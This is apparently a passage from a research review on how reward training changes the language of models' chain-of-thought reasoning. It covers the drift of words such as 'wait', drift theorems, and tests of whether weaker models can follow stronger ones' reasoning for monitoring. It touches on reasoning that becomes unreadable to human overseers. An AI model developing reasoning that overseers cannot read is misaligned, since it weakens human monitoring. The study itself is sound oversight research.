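| o3 and GPT-5 | "Redwood", from the name of a research organisation, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing | A broader meaning, or repeated mistakes about who is running the test |
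| GPT-5.3-Codex | Words in other scripts within English sentences | Structural drift by an English measure, often with the meaning intact |

"Watchers" is the best candidate for semantic drift because the researchers followed the same word across training. But a model that writes more about oversight will use "watchers" for overseers more often, even if the word keeps its ordinary meaning. A task with a real scoreboard would help to distinguish a change in meaning from a change in topic. If the model used "scoreboard" there for its own hidden grader, the word's meaning would have changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to find these terms, which are much less conspicuous than "disclaim disclaim".

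The most conspicuous oddities, the repeated strings, may not come from outcome reward. One of the researchers who studied o3 writes in the discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* that the strings seem to come almost entirely from later safety training. In this researcher's view, reward training produced changes of meaning but not the extreme repetition. Others reply that models from most other companies write much plainer English, including some that probably received more reward training than o3. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because those companies may also have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, and they seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

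Non-Latin script made up 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens, about 34 times the 0.016 per cent for GPT-5, according to OpenAI's system card for the newer model. These figures don't count foreign words in Latin script, such as Spanish or German ones. Apollo Research, which tested the model, found that the foreign words often made sense in context. They were also more common when the reasoning had fallen into loops, so some may be a symptom of a breakdown.

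None of these examples shows pragmatic drift.

### Where "wait" came from

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero began to write "wait" when reconsidering a step, and called this an "aha moment". A word that is common after reward training may have been common before it, but "wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. Part of the spike may reflect longer responses, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 and responses became much longer at that point.

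Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the use of the word "wait" through the training of many openly available models. In 18 cases, reward training began with a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that learnt from written-out reasoning adopted it.

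| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reward | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1's reasoning | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, middle stage | Text that included reasoning | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, reward stage | Reward | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The first two models are useful to compare because both started from Qwen2.5-32B. Their starting accuracies differ because the team used different prompts. Both became good at mathematics, but only the one trained on another model's reasoning learnt to write "wait".

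Reward training can change how a model uses a word it already knows, which is a mild kind of structural drift. In OLMo-3, "wait" became more than twice as common, and repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more frequent. The share of uses written as "Wait" with a comma fell from 88.9 to 37.5 per cent. The outcome depends on the training method. When Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" and then applied their own version of reward training, the word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent.

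To see whether the meaning of "wait" had changed, the team gave OLMo-3 partial solutions to continue, half of them with an arithmetic error inserted. Before reward training, the model wrote "wait" after 47.1 per cent of the solutions with an error and 19.9 per cent of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent. The word became much more frequent, but its meaning changed little if a message's meaning is the belief it produces. When half of all solutions contain an error, a reader who sees "wait" should be 70 per cent sure of an error before the training and 74 per cent sure after it. When only 1 in 20 does, the figures are 11 and 13 per cent.

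The study also gives a reason to distrust language models as judges of such changes. Kou and colleagues had human experts label 60 sentences according to whether the model was revising an earlier step. The share of revisions estimated from these labels rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent during reward training. Labels from one model judge showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, while those from a second model also showed a rise.

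Some apparent new shorthand may be inherited too. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* examines DeepSeek V3.2, which received less reward for longer reasoning. In logic puzzles with animal names, the model wrote full sentences at first and later dropped verbs and spaces. It also shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". An efficient new code should save tokens, but "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. A passage that took 92 tokens in shorthand took 89 with the full words.

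The post explains the shorthand as an imitation of people's hurried notes. An error in the model's Chinese supports this. The model wrote a character that made no sense but sounded the same as the right one, a typical slip when people type Chinese phonetically. The model doesn't type, so it had probably learnt the mistake from human text. However, the post compares early and late parts of the same chains of thought, not the model before and after reward training, so training may still have made the shorthand more common.

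### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller, in their paper of October 2026, ask what outcome reward permits in principle. They define a model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

where *P*(*z*,*y*|*x*) is the probability that human language gives to reasoning *z* and answer *y* for question *x*. This is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from human language. Nobody can calculate *P*, so the definition serves for proofs and not for measurement.

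The formula averages over what people would write, as RealNLL did in the relay, so it mainly penalises a model for giving low probability to human text. A model that writes exactly as people do half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of only about ln 2, or 0.69. The formula also counts any specialisation as drift. A model that always gives the same solution in perfect English has infinite drift, because it gives zero probability to every other solution that people might write.

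The first theorem states that if training only requires the expected reward not to fall, there is no limit to how far a model can drift. The proof blends the starting model with one that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. As the second model gets more weight, the drift grows without limit and the reward never falls. This confirms that unreadable reasoning need not lower the reward. But the proof would also work if the second model always wrote the most ordinary solution, so unlimited drift in this sense doesn't require strange language.

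The second theorem shows that drift has a finite limit when a model is trained on worked solutions and its fit to them does not get worse. The limit depends on the starting model and the solutions, and could be very large. If the solutions came from a model that had already drifted, the new model would learn to write the same way. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular model trained on worked solutions may drift further than one trained on reward.

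Their third theorem, which has the most worrying implication, states that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning close to human language without giving up some performance. The proof relies on the fact that an ideal model never gives a wrong answer, whereas people sometimes do, so the model is infinitely far from human language however it words its reasoning.

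For example, suppose people solve a problem correctly 60 per cent of the time. A model copies their correct solutions with probability *q* and their wrong ones otherwise. Its drift is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{q}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{1-q}$$

This is about 1.2 when the model is right 99 per cent of the time and 3.0 when it is right 99.99 per cent. Yet a person might have written any of the solutions, and every word has its usual meaning.

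Sullivan and Koller recognise that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but argue that these are also language drift. If a model kept people's usual reasoning on a problem they usually get wrong, but gave correct answers, it would attach right answers to wrong arguments, so the arguments would no longer mean what they used to. This could happen, but the model could instead write the rare correct human argument more often, as in the example. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better performance requires less readable reasoning, and the paper includes no experiment on this point.

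The definition also can't distinguish the three kinds of drift. Dropping articles, swapping the words for two colours and favouring one true sentence over another all shift probability away from what people write, and the formula adds these shifts into a single number.

### Guessing the answer from part of the reasoning

Sullivan and Koller used three small base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They trained each model five times on worked solutions and five times by rewarding correct answers, then tested how well other models could follow the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) had used a related design to study whether weaker models can follow stronger ones, which matters if companies want cheap models to monitor expensive ones.

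The test cuts each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90 per cent of the way through. Three small outside models read the partial text without the question and guess the final answer. A guess counts as correct if it matches the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The score is the area between the curves for the two kinds of training, and a negative score means the reward-trained model was harder to follow.

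| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training (%) | 8 | 3 | 61 |
| Accuracy after worked solutions (%) | 32 | 24 | 63 |
| Accuracy after reward (%) | 23 | 12 | 79 |
| Outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Outside readers, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Copies from other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Copies from other runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

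*Accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the model's only answer or the first of several was correct.*

Reward-trained Llama and Gemma were harder to follow than the versions that learnt from worked solutions, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. Qwen was the exception. Before training, it could already solve many of the problems, but it often went on to invent and answer another question. Only the last answer counted for the reward, so about two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a task requires behaviour the model doesn't yet have. This fits the results, but it rests on one exception among three models. Training Qwen on a task it couldn't already do would test the explanation directly.

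The last two rows use a version of the partner swap, in which the readers were copies of the writer from separate runs with the same kind of training. The lower scores for Llama and Gemma suggest that each reward-trained run had drifted in its own direction. But the copies trained on worked solutions had all imitated the same human texts, so one would expect them to read each other's writing well.

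The same problem affects the outside readers' scores. The researchers compared the two kinds of training with each other but not with the models before training, so reward may have made the reasoning harder to follow, or the worked solutions may have made it easier. The score also depends on where the decisive calculation comes, and even a perfectly clear argument will score poorly if that calculation is in its final tenth.

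The readers were all models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters rather than people. Such models may fail on a text that a person would find easy, or understand one that a person couldn't. Sullivan and Koller cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who compressed text into a form that language models could still read but people couldn't.

The test can also miss a change of meaning, because a reader can often work out the answer from the numbers alone. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 with a 30 per cent discount. The reward-trained Llama wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", subtracted $30 and correctly answered $70. Sullivan and Koller cite this as a change in what the words refer to, but a reader could guess 70 without noticing that the model had wrongly given the price of grooming as the price of the dog.

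Another of their examples looks more like a new convention. In a problem where Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, the reward-trained model wrote "2 - 25 = 23", a false equation that gives the right answer. In another problem, a reward-trained Llama wrote that 6 more than 38 is "6 + 38 = 44". Both equations follow the number order of the English phrase, which is harmless in addition but reverses a subtraction. If the model regularly writes "2 - 25" to mean 25 minus 2, its minus sign has changed meaning. One example can't establish that, but testing the model on many problems with the phrase "fewer than" could.
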